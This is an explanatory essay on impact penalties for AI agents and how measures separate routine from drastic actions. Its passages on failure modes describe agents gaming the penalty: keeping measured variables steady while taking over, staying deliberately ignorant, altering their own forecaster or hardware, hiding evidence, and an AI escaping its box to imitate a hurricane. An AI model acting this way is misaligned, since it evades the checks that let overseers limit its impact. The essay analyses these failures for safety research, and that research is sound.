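# Impact penalties for AI agents and how they tell routine actions from large ones

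## What an impact penalty is and what it has to decide

An impact penalty is a term that designers add to an AI agent's objective so that the agent does its job without changing much else. The agent earns points for the task, loses points according to how much its actions change the rest of the world, and picks the plan with the highest net score. A cleaning robot with a working penalty would mop the floor and leave the furniture, the wiring and the people roughly as they would have been otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in turning "changing much else" into a number, because every action changes the future in some way, and some routine actions change it a great deal.

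### Why a list of forbidden harms runs out

The obvious alternative to an impact penalty is to list what the agent must not do. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) illustrates the problem with this approach using three harmless-looking goals: making paperclips, filtering the spam from an account and curing one person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue these as its owners expect, by improving a production line, sorting messages or testing compounds. A very powerful one could achieve the same goals by turning the Earth's resources over to paperclip production, shutting down the internet or killing the patient along with the tumour. The designer can add a rule against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then one against reducing their happiness or liberty, but the list has to keep growing as the AI gains more options.

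*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls. An objective that mentions only the box gives everything else zero weight, so the robot will damage any of these things if that helps it move the box even slightly better. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for such problems, calls listing every constraint "labor-intensive and brittle".

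Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to hope that one general penalty could cover the harms designers didn't think to list. Side effects resemble each other across very different jobs. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Side effects also tend to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and a disruption is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. But some changes are welcome, and a penalty on the size of changes discourages those too. The list is still useful, because a hard constraint works well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) grant in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

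### The cauldron, and some vocabulary

Most work on impact penalties borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, gives the standard definitions. The *agent* is the system that acts. At each step it chooses an *action*, using a rule called its *policy*. It receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the current situation is, and aims for the largest total over time. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. An *expected value* is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an 80% chance of 10 points has an expected value of 8. The *Q-value* of an action here means the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it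 takes that action and then acts as well as possible. If opening a door earns nothing in itself but lets the agent collect a reward of 1 two steps later, and no other reward is available, the Q-value of opening it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the scene in a Stanford talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *AI Alignment*, to show how maximizing expected utility can lead to this behavior. His broom has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The goal looks modest, since a second cauldronful adds no utility. But the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera may be faulty or its memory corrupt, as *Task (AI goal)* points out in Arbital, an online reference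 work on AI alignment. Another bucket therefore always raises expected utility a little. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, supposes a broom that is already 99.9% sure. If another bucket would raise that to 99.91%, expected utility would rise by 0.0001, and the broom would pour it because nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

One remedy is to let the broom settle for a good enough result. Arbital's version accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, which removes the incentive for endless extra effort. But a policy that floods the whole workshop also clears the 0.95 threshold, so the broom still needs a reason to prefer a dry floor, which an impact penalty provides. If the penalty for the water from a surplus bucket is even 0.001, it is ten times what the broom gains by pouring it.

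### The equation

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form as

**U = u − μR**

Here u is the task utility, the score for doing the job. R is the impact penalty, and μ is the penalty weight, the amount of task utility that one unit of impact cancels out. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected U.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach with little effort, and they put no limit on R. If u were unlimited, a large enough gain in u could outweigh any penalty. Suppose each paperclip is worth one point and μ is 0.01. A plan that makes a trillion clips with an impact of a billion loses only ten million points to the penalty, so it still scores very high. If u counts only the first thousand clips, as in Stuart Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the same plan earns 1,000 points and loses ten million, which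 leaves its score far below zero.

A comment under that post explains the effect of capping u. The agent can always take the null action, which means doing nothing and carries no penalty. If u runs from 0 to 1, no plan with μR greater than 1 can beat doing nothing, so the agent will never accept an impact above 1/μ. Capping R would have the opposite effect, because once R reached its maximum, further damage would add no penalty. Some impact measures are bounded by definition (a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1). For those, the designer has to set μ high enough that μ times the maximum R exceeds any utility the task can provide.

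This example uses invented numbers to show how the weight works. An agent has an order for 1,000 paperclips, and u is the fraction of the order it expects to fill. If it uses the wire in the storeroom, u = 0.90 and R = 2. If it buys all the wire in the region, it is nearly certain to fill the order but leaves other factories short, so u = 0.99 and R = 20.

| Penalty weight μ | U, storeroom wire | U, regional buy-up | U, do nothing | The agent's choice |
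|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0 | regional buy-up |
| 0.01 | 0.880 | 0.790 | 0 | storeroom wire |
| 0.5 | −0.100 | −9.010 | 0 | do nothing |

The plans and their impacts stay the same from row to row, and only μ, the weight on impact, changes. The storeroom plan wins for any μ between 0.005 and 0.45. The numbers in this example were chosen to make that range comfortably wide. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist.

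### Three choices behind every penalty

Krakovna and colleagues split the penalty into a baseline and a deviation measure, which they multiply by a scaling parameter. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the same division to classify the problems with existing proposals. The symbol for the scaling parameter varies (β in one paper, λ in the other, μ here), but in each case the designer has to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and the size of the scaling parameter.

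The *baseline* is the world that an impact penalty compares with the agent's world. The simplest candidate is the world as it was when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues reject it because an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to resist all change, including changes caused by the weather or other people. They consider instead a world in which the agent stays passive, while Armstrong and Levinstein use one in which the AI was never turned on. Passivity can itself cause harm, for example when a robot suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box.

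The *deviation measure* turns the difference between the two worlds into a number. In his talk, Yudkowsky considers a crude measure that counts how many things in the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. This seems to work only while the model is coarse. Once the agent learns about gravity, its model shows that a moving hand pulls on everything else, including the moon, which it accelerates by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. Every action then disturbs everything and receives the same penalty. A penalty common to all actions cannot change their order, so the agent either does nothing or behaves as if it had no penalty. Measuring how far things move, instead of counting them, avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as either a constant feature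 of a room or a constant change. Instead of positions, some later measures compare what the agent could still achieve after acting, which is the idea behind attainable utility.

The *penalty weight* helps separate wanted effects from unwanted ones. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that could break a vase by taking a short cut with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible. Suppose the weighted penalty for each is 0.2, while the short cut adds 0.05 to the reward and the omelette adds 1. The first agent walks round the vase and the second breaks the eggs, as they should. The second agent breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, and the first would break the vase if the short cut added as much reward. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight also has to convert units of impact into units of reward. In *Conservative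 Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat it as a loose expression of how much the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

All of this assumes that the agent can predict what its actions will do. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, treats the agent's prediction model as a separate component, alongside the baseline and the measure. This makes sense because an agent choosing between plans has only forecasts to go on. It can therefore limit only its *foreseeable* impact, which is the change in the probabilities of outcomes as judged before acting. The actual impact may be much larger or smaller.

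These pieces came together over about eight years. In a 2012 post, Armstrong asked readers to help formalise the idea that a world containing a reduced-impact AI should look much like a world without it. He followed it with a second post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, in 2013. His manuscript with Levinstein is dated 2015 but came out only in May 2017, when he announced it in a one-line note, *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (Armstrong, 2017). By then, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had presented the problem to machine-learning researchers as avoiding side effects. Researchers then developed measures they could run in small simulated worlds: relative reachability from Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, attainable utility preservation from Turner and colleagues in 2019, and revisions and successors of both through 2020. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman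 and Bayati, 2026) still uses the same form, a score minus a weighted deviation from a cautious default, for present-day coding agents, and adjusts the weight as the agent works.

### What "ordinary" can mean

A good penalty would allow ordinary actions and stop drastic ones. But people may call an action ordinary because its effects are small, because it is done often, or because it is easily undone. These properties mostly occur together in daily life, so it is easy to design a measure around one of them and assume it will capture the others too.

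An action's size, rarity and reversibility need not go together. Breaking an egg is a small and very common act that nobody can reverse. Amodei and colleagues mention a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Pressing it is rare and has an enormous effect, yet somebody with access to the button might restore the current a minute later, though not whatever the outage had spoiled. The strictest reachability measure that Krakovna and colleagues discuss penalises only what the agent cannot reverse. It would penalise breaking the egg but not causing the blackout, if the power came back with nothing else lost.

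Frequency is also an unreliable guide. Lindner and colleagues call an action typical, like moving about, if agents commonly use it for many different tasks, and atypical, like firing a weapon, if they do not. They observe that in a world where small disturbances grow, even typical actions lead to a very different future. A penalty on all of that difference stops the agent from moving, and one light enough to let it move may also allow harm it should have prevented. In the cases that follow, an action can be ordinary in one sense but not in another. The first is the very common act of making someone breakfast, on a day when the choice between apricots and biscuits happens to decide an election.

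## Breakfast on election day and effects nobody can foresee

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious man on the morning of a very close election. The AI serves him apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason he votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins because of his vote. Armstrong and Levinstein hold that the breakfast should not count as high impact, even though it decided who governs, because all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close.

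If the penalty for the breakfast included the whole election, the agent would also have no guidance. Coffee, burnt toast or a late start might each have changed the man's mood, so every option would carry the same enormous penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider what someone could have predicted before the AI acted, rather than what actually followed.

To compare a world with the AI to a world without it, they imagine that the signal that switches the AI on has to pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI comes on, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal. For any outcome A, such as a win for Alice, P(A|X) is the probability of A given that the AI came on, and P(A|¬X) is the probability of A given that it stayed off. Low impact means, roughly, that these two probabilities are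 close for the outcomes people care about.

### The breakfast in numbers

In an illustrative case, the man would eat biscuits if there were no AI, and he would have a 0.3 probability of voting for Alice. If the AI serves him apricots, that probability rises to 0.7. His vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, so serving apricots raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.4 × 0.0001, or 0.00004. A second AI tampers with the count and raises her chance from 0.5 to 0.99, a change of 0.49. Both AIs may put Alice in office, but the foreseeable impact of the tampering is about 12,000 times that of the breakfast.

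Let R be this change in probability, let the task utility be at most 1, and set μ to 10. The penalty for the breakfast is then 0.0004, which hardly affects the agent's choice. The penalty for the tampering is 4.9, which exceeds the maximum task utility.

Now suppose the AI learns that everyone else's votes will split evenly, so this man's ballot will decide the election. With only that new knowledge, serving the same apricots shifts Alice's chance of winning by the full 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 4, so the agent will not serve them. It can still serve biscuits, which leave the election as it would have been without the AI.

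Armstrong and Levinstein's definition supports this change of verdict, but their stated reason does not, since trifles can swing a tied election whether or not the AI knows about the tie. The definition is the better guide here because an AI that can tell which ballots are decisive could determine who governs through its choice of breakfasts. A penalty that ignored each breakfast as trivial would let the AI quietly gain a great deal of power. Armstrong and Levinstein note in passing that an AI's limited foresight helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones, because when the AI cannot predict an outcome well, its two probabilities for that outcome tend to be close.

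The order of the calculation also matters. *The mathematics of reduced impact* specifies that the AI should estimate the probability of an outcome with the AI on, estimate it again with the AI off, and only then subtract. Suppose the AI believes that being on will unpredictably change the path of a later hurricane, which could hit any of a hundred coasts. Each coast has a 1% chance of being hit either way, so the difference is zero for every coast. If the AI instead estimated directly how different the two futures would be, it would find a 99% chance that the hurricane hits a different coast and conclude that its impact was large whatever it did.

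### Sorting worlds into cells

A full description of a world includes whether the AI is running, so each fully described world is possible under only one of X and ¬X. Comparing such worlds one by one therefore always shows a total difference. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by *coarse-graining*. They choose many varied measurements and group all worlds with the same readings into one cell. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions of such variables, if not billions.

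The variables don't need careful definitions, because they serve only to make it hard for a large change to go undetected. "The Shanghai closing numbers" can mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists. A few variables have to be left out, such as the AI's own electricity use, which would reveal X immediately, although the noise in a whole region's consumption could hide it.

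With V standing for one complete set of readings, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

**R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|**

Suppose 20 independent yes/no variables each have a 50% chance of "yes" if the AI stays off. They define 2²⁰ (1,048,576) cells, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI forces one variable to "yes" and leaves the others alone, half the cells become impossible and the other half double in probability. Every cell's probability changes by about one in a million, so this maximum, R, is also about one in a million.

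*Total variation distance* adds up the same changes across all the cells and halves the sum. For the single forced variable it is 0.5, half the largest possible value. The philosopher Derek Shiller uses the same quantity to measure the effects of everyday acts and calls it a "probability shift". In Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, buying a certain cereal would have massive effects if it shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, but not if the shift were 10⁻²⁰.

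| Variables the AI forces | R, the largest change in one cell | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000095 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 19 | 0.499999 | 0.999998 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |

The maximum stays tiny until the AI has determined nearly every variable, then jumps. It therefore detects well when the world has been pushed into one particular state, which is close to what Armstrong and Levinstein wanted, since they hoped to stop an AI before it made sweeping changes. But if one of the 20 variables is the winner of the election, an AI can rig the result completely for a penalty of one in a million. A designer could compensate by setting the weight μ above a million, but each further variable of this kind would double the weight required, and the plan uses millions of them. Real variables are neither independent nor evenly balanced, so the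 actual figures would be less extreme. Armstrong and Levinstein also acknowledge that "softer" versions of the maximum could work.

Total variation distance would detect the rigged election, but it handles small, widespread effects poorly. If an AI nudged each of a billion independent fifty-fifty variables from 0.5 to 0.5001, nobody watching any one of them would notice, but the total variation distance would be about 0.998. Since the maximum is 1, the AI could then do something much worse with almost no increase in its penalty. Neither way of combining the cells works well for both small and large numbers of variables.

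Any list of measurements also gives the AI a reason to keep the readings steady while changing other things. *The mathematics of reduced impact* acknowledges that an AI could in theory take over the universe without much altering national incomes or the number of funny cat pictures people view. It suggests that enough varied measurements might make the attempt not worth the risk for an AI whose task offers only a limited reward.

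### The value of knowing that the AI is on

Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure asks how useful it would be to learn that the AI came on. If an AI has taken over the world, that fact matters more than almost anything else a forecaster could learn. If it has made one breakfast, the fact should be about as informative as any other. The formula uses a large set of utility functions, chosen to cover roughly everything humans might care about, and a large set of facts that could be true whether the AI is on or off:

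**R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|**

E is an expected value, and the maximum is taken over every utility function u′ in the set and every selection S of the facts. The set must exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on.

This maximum causes a problem in the breakfast case. Let u′ be 1 if Alice wins and 0 otherwise. With no extra facts, learning that the AI was turned on changes the expected value by 0.00004, as before. But S may include the fact that everyone else's votes split evenly, which is compatible with the AI being on or off. Given that fact, the difference is 0.4. Since R takes the largest value over all selections, it is at least 0.4 even if the AI does not know the race is tied. The formula therefore gives the kind of large value its inventors set out to avoid. Averaging over the facts, weighted by their probability, instead of taking the maximum would bring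 the value back to 0.00004.

Their verbal description suggests a different calculation, in which X counts as important only if it stands out from other facts. In a tied race X would not stand out, because learning that it rained in one district, or that a bus broke down, might change Alice's chances just as much. This version matches their original reason for excusing the breakfast. But it would also excuse an AI that knew about the tie and picked the apricots on purpose, so it is a poor guard against deliberate steering.

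*The mathematics of reduced impact* contains a subtler version, based on how the AI's presence changes the importance of other facts. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of light and sound could hijack a human mind. If a superintelligence is trying to take over that year, the pattern matters more. An AI that had to keep the relative importance of such facts unchanged could use only information that would have mattered anyway, which would make taking over much harder. The post leaves open how to measure importance.

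### Undetectability, and a sign to reverse

Armstrong and Levinstein model low impact on a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace, so that nobody today could tell from any evidence whether that person existed. To apply this to an AI, they pick a slice of the future, such as the state of the world fifty years on, and ask whether an ideal reasoner could tell from it that the AI had been turned on. The ideal reasoner starts with the same background information as the AI but has unlimited computing power.

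In the first version, R is the difference that the AI *expects the ideal reasoner to find* between the two futures. The AI therefore averages after subtracting, when the safe order is to average first. Suppose the AI knows that the man's vote is decisive but not whether apricots push him towards Alice or Bob. By its own estimate the two possibilities cancel out, so the breakfast doesn't change Alice's chance. But if the AI thinks an ideal reasoner could work out the direction, it expects that reasoner to find a shift of 0.4 one way or the other, so R is 0.4. A related problem, according to the two authors, is that a reasoner with unlimited power and the complete record might always detect the AI, however little it did.

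Their second version gives the ideal reasoner a growing random sample of the record. R is the smallest proportion of the data at which the evidence is expected to favour one answer by more than ten to one, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. An AI that has covered the planet in factories leaves evidence everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough to detect it, while an AI that made breakfast leaves so little that a much larger sample is needed.

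As printed, though, a *larger* R means a smaller impact, so the formula cannot be used directly in U = u − μR. Suppose a millionth of the data is enough to reveal the factories, but revealing the breakfast takes 60%. The penalty would then be 0.000001μ for the factories and 0.6μ for the breakfast, and the agent would minimize its penalty by being as conspicuous as possible. Replacing R with 1 − R corrects this, making the penalty 0.999999μ for the factories and 0.4μ for the breakfast.

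Even with the right sign, the measure penalizes the agent for harmless evidence of its work. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on the difficulties facing such penalties, questions why designers would want to count people's noticing as an unwanted effect. An agent penalized for every trace it leaves also has a motive to hide what it does, which is a bad habit to encourage in a powerful system.

### Comparing the shape of the future

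The last family of measures in the paper compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions, not what the worlds contain. The future could go many ways without a powerful AI, but an unrestrained one would probably narrow it to the few outcomes it wants. Averages, variances and the number of peaks might reveal this narrowing, but Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI could reproduce the original shape with entirely different outcomes. For example, a coin toss between two kinds of paperclip planet has the same spread as a coin toss between Alice and Bob.

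Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard tool for comparing distributions. For distributions P and Q, it takes the logarithm of P/Q for each outcome, weights it by P and adds up the results. If an outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q, P/Q involves dividing by zero and the total is infinite. The event X is certain when the AI is on and impossible when it is off, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does and cannot rank the AI's plans.

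Coarse-graining removes part of the problem. In the example with 20 variables, the KL divergence of the world with the AI from the world without it is exactly one bit for each variable the AI forces, so forcing ten variables scores 10 and forcing all twenty scores 20. This scale is more even than either column of the table. The divergence in the other direction is infinite if the AI rules out even one cell. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying a bounded relative of KL from the family of Bregman divergences, but leave open whether it would work.

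Near-infinite penalties can be as bad as infinite ones. An Arbital article describes Yudkowsky's objection to a proposed penalty written as a fraction, whose denominator could get very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous impacts. To avoid this, the penalty for a scenario must not grow faster than the scenario's probability shrinks.

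### A hurricane on purpose

Arbital sets out a more natural-looking penalty, the expected distance between the outcome of a plan and the outcome of doing nothing:

**R ∝ E[ ‖(o|π₀) − (o|πₖ)‖ ]**

Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, πₖ is the plan being considered, and o is the outcome. The double bars measure the distance between the two outcomes, for example how far all the atoms have moved. With this measure, the faint pull a moving hand exerts on the moon counts for very little, but an action's effect on the weather can still count for a lot, because a tiny disturbance grows until the air is in a completely different arrangement.

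Suppose that a year after *any* action, the air molecules are on average 100 units from where they would have been. If the AI steers a hurricane into a city, that also moves them by 100 units. Making toast already incurs the maximum penalty, so steering the hurricane adds nothing to it. Arbital calls this permissiveness inside chaotic systems. Since the air will end up somewhere else anyway, the agent can choose where without increasing its penalty.

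Comparing probabilities separates the two cases. If the city had a 1% chance of a hurricane, making toast leaves it at 1%, while steering one there raises it to nearly 100%. This reply depends on the claim that a disturbance can determine whether a storm occurs without changing the storm's probability. Brett Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* supports that claim for mathematically chaotic systems. If the butterfly had not flapped its wings, the tornado might well never have happened, but given enough time, the flap makes practically no difference to the probability of a tornado. Park compares the process to a drop of ink in water, which spreads evenly through the glass wherever it lands. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the butterfly image, had remarked that a flap could just as well prevent a tornado.

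The result may not hold for a very capable agent. A butterfly can flap in a huge range of slightly different ways, and the proportion that lead to a tornado is about the same as when it doesn't flap. But an agent that knew the exact state of the air and could select one exact flap could aim for the tornado.

How much an action changes an AI's predictions depends sharply on what the AI knows. Suppose a hurricane forms whenever an odd number of 100 switches are up, so that flipping any one switch always changes the outcome. If an AI flips one switch and is 95% sure of the position of each of the other 99, the flip changes the probability it assigns to a hurricane by only about 0.00003. If it is 99.99% sure of each, the change is 0.98. The penalty therefore misses chaotic effects only while the agent can't predict them, and the agent can't aim for effects it can't predict.

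Commenters under *The mathematics of reduced impact* debated this point. In one scenario, an AI answers "yes" to a question, the answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can, to return the world to its baseline. The reply was that the penalty uses the AI's beliefs at the time it chooses, and a sneeze doesn't change the probability it assigns to a hurricane. This resolves the sneeze scenario but not less chaotic cases in which the AI can foresee what its answer will lead people to do.

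### The same dispute in moral philosophy

Philosophers have argued about unforeseeable effects for a different reason. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, nobody may ever know which act is right. James Lenman gave the best-known version of this argument in 2000. In his example, a bandit named Richard, living in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Hitler. Judged by its actual consequences, sparing her may have been a catastrophe.

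Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees that such effects do not fade. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and everything those children later do. The good and bad effects don't actually cancel out either. Their sum behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 independent effects of size 1 typically leave a net effect of about 100. They do cancel in *expectation*, because the helper has no more reason to expect the change to produce a saint than a tyrant. Greaves concludes that for effects of this simple kind, foreseeable consequences alone decide which act has the higher expected value. Armstrong and Levinstein reason the same way about the breakfast, also averaging over possible outcomes before comparing acts.

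Lenman objects that this treats a lack of evidence as evidence of equal probability, which can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover might give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (one of ten colours). Greaves thinks Lenman exaggerates the difficulty for simple cases, but accepts that this reasoning does not apply at all in complex ones. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which leaves the problem worse than she believes.

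An impact penalty has some of the same trouble. For the weather, the two probabilities agree because of how chaotic systems behave, regardless of what anyone knows. Shiller gives a similar argument for any world with enough genuine chance in it. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck makes no difference to the next draw if someone then shuffles fairly. A voter's reaction to apricots may not involve that kind of chance, and the AI's probabilities may reflect only its ignorance.

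Falling back on actual consequences does not easily solve the problem, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that talk of an act's actual consequences either makes no sense or rests on a startling assumption about such facts. Joanna Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), a reply to Lenman, offers a more practical answer. It argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we can't trace most of the effects. By the same reasoning, an AI's designer could have good evidence that tampering with vote counts changes elections and that making breakfast generally does not, without being able to trace all the effects of either.

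### Poison with no known victim

Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable effects could permit an agent to release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. It also suggests that the whole approach may confuse the agent's picture of the world with the world itself.

Suppose a poison will kill exactly one person, at random, in a town of 10,000. A penalty based on each inhabitant's separate risk would register an increase of no more than 0.0001 for anyone. But the probability that the poison kills *somebody* has risen from 0 to 1, so a measure that includes this outcome gives the maximum penalty, even though the victim is unknown. The death would also count as foreseeable under Greaves's definition, which includes very unlikely outcomes if the choice changes their probability in a definite way.

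In the harder version, the poison leaves no distinctive trace. Suppose about 100 people in the town die each year, give or take ten, and the measurements include only the total. One extra death then produces a total variation distance of about 0.04, a tenth of the score for apricots in a race the AI knows to be tied. The penalty is small because one more death is well within the ordinary variation. The measure based on the value of knowing X does better if one of its utility functions counts deaths, because the expected number then rises by 1, however much the total varies from year to year.

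The agent may also not know that the substance is a poison. A penalty based on the agent's forecasts cannot cover a harm the agent does not foresee, but it can apply when the agent suspects one. If the agent thinks releasing the substance has a 10% chance of causing a death, it receives a penalty of 0.1μ for the release. It can avoid this penalty by testing the substance first and releasing it only if it turns out to be harmless.

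### When the agent gets better at predicting

Whether the penalty allows the breakfast depends on what the AI knows, so the answer can change as the AI improves. With μ at 10 and a breakfast worth 0.8 points of task utility, the agent will serve apricots as long as it puts the chance that the man's vote is decisive below 0.2. Better polling data could raise its estimate above 0.2 overnight. More generally, a penalty that works well while the AI has a simple model of the world may stop working once the AI understands how much its actions affect, perhaps when it is already too clever to switch off. Arbital calls this danger a treacherous context change. If the penalty is based on expected distance, the change removes the restraint, because every action gets the maximum penalty. If it is based on foreseeable probabilities, the change more often adds restraint, because the AI finds large effects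 in actions it used to think harmless. This is safer, unless the designers respond by lowering μ.

An agent can even benefit from not knowing what effect its action will have. If the AI knows the man's vote is decisive but not which way apricots push him, its estimates cancel and R is 0. If it asks him, R becomes 0.4 whatever he answers, so an agent that wants to serve apricots has a reason not to ask. There is no such incentive with the poison, because its effect can only go one way and a test can only lower the expected penalty. The problem arises with effects that could go in either direction, which are common in elections.

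Designers could use a fixed standard of foresight instead of one that rises with the AI's ability. A deliberately weak forecaster would still treat the breakfast as harmless, but a more capable AI could then use breakfasts to choose election winners without being penalized. The ideal reasoner from the undetectability measure would close that gap, but it would penalize the AI for consequences the AI cannot foresee. The AI's own best forecast is the most sensible of the three standards, since the AI can aim at any effect it can foresee. It still needs some safeguard against deliberate ignorance, such as a rule that the AI must look into any effect it has reason to think might be large. Arbital also suggests using an impact measure to bring large effects to the operators' attention, so an AI that discovers its breakfast would decide an election could ask them whether to go ahead.

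The forecaster also needs protection. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates the penalty R with its own probability estimates, so an AI that can modify itself could change the penalty by changing those estimates. One answer is that an AI committed to low impact would try to keep its later versions committed too, but they do not find this fully reassuring. If the programmers define the penalty as the output of a certain piece of hardware, the AI can lower it by altering the hardware, and even a well-defined forecaster can go wrong if the AI changes the data that reaches it.

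## A vase on a conveyor belt and what an action is compared with

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which the AI was never turned on, is enough for a single decision about breakfast. For an agent that acts many times in a row, other possible baselines include the world as it was at the start and the world that would follow if the agent stopped acting now. Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small simulated worlds, including one with a vase on a conveyor belt.

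The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The designers want the agent to do this and then leave the vase where it is safe. An agent with no impact penalty almost always does, which means that a failure in this world comes from the penalty.

### Three baselines on one belt

Suppose the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 1, and the vase would otherwise have fallen at step 5. The baselines match at first and then diverge.

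| Baseline | Comparison world at step 1 | Comparison world at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | vase on the belt | vase on the belt |
| Inaction since the start | vase on the belt | vase in pieces |
| Stepwise inaction | vase on the belt | vase safe, off the belt |

The *starting state* baseline works here because the vase was whole at the start and the agent has no reason to break it. But as Amodei and colleagues warned, this baseline goes wrong when the world changes by itself. In a second environment, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, while the agent has to reach a square elsewhere. The agent would receive a penalty once the person ate the sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt on its way. This is called *interference* because the agent stops a change it did not cause.

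*Inaction since the start* removes that incentive, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing. But the vase breaks in that world, so after the rescue the agent receives a penalty at every step for having a whole vase where the baseline has a broken one. It has already collected its 50 points, so it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it fall. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own task to return to the baseline.

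*Stepwise inaction*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would be a new deviation from the baseline.

### Relative reachability

One simple deviation measure, *unreachability*, is based on how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state. It gives the maximum score of 1 to any irreversible difference, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break an egg for its task could then break anything else without increasing its penalty.

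Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the world could be in and measures how much harder each has become to reach. Let reach(x→y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y and γ is a discount factor. If no route exists, reach is 0. With c for the current state, b for the baseline state and |S| for the number of possible states, the penalty is

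**R = (1/|S|) × Σ max( reach(b→s) − reach(c→s), 0 )**

The sum runs over all states s. The maximum with zero means that losses count and gains do not.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases, which has four possible states. With γ set to 1, reach is 1 if a route exists and 0 if not:

| From | To: both whole | To: only vase 1 broken | To: only vase 2 broken | To: both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
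| Both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent breaks vase 1 and both vases are whole in the baseline, two of the four states become unreachable and R is 1/2. If vase 2 would have broken in the baseline, breaking vase 1 removes only one state that was reachable from the baseline, and R is 1/4. If the agent breaks both vases when both would have survived, R is 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 in all three cases.

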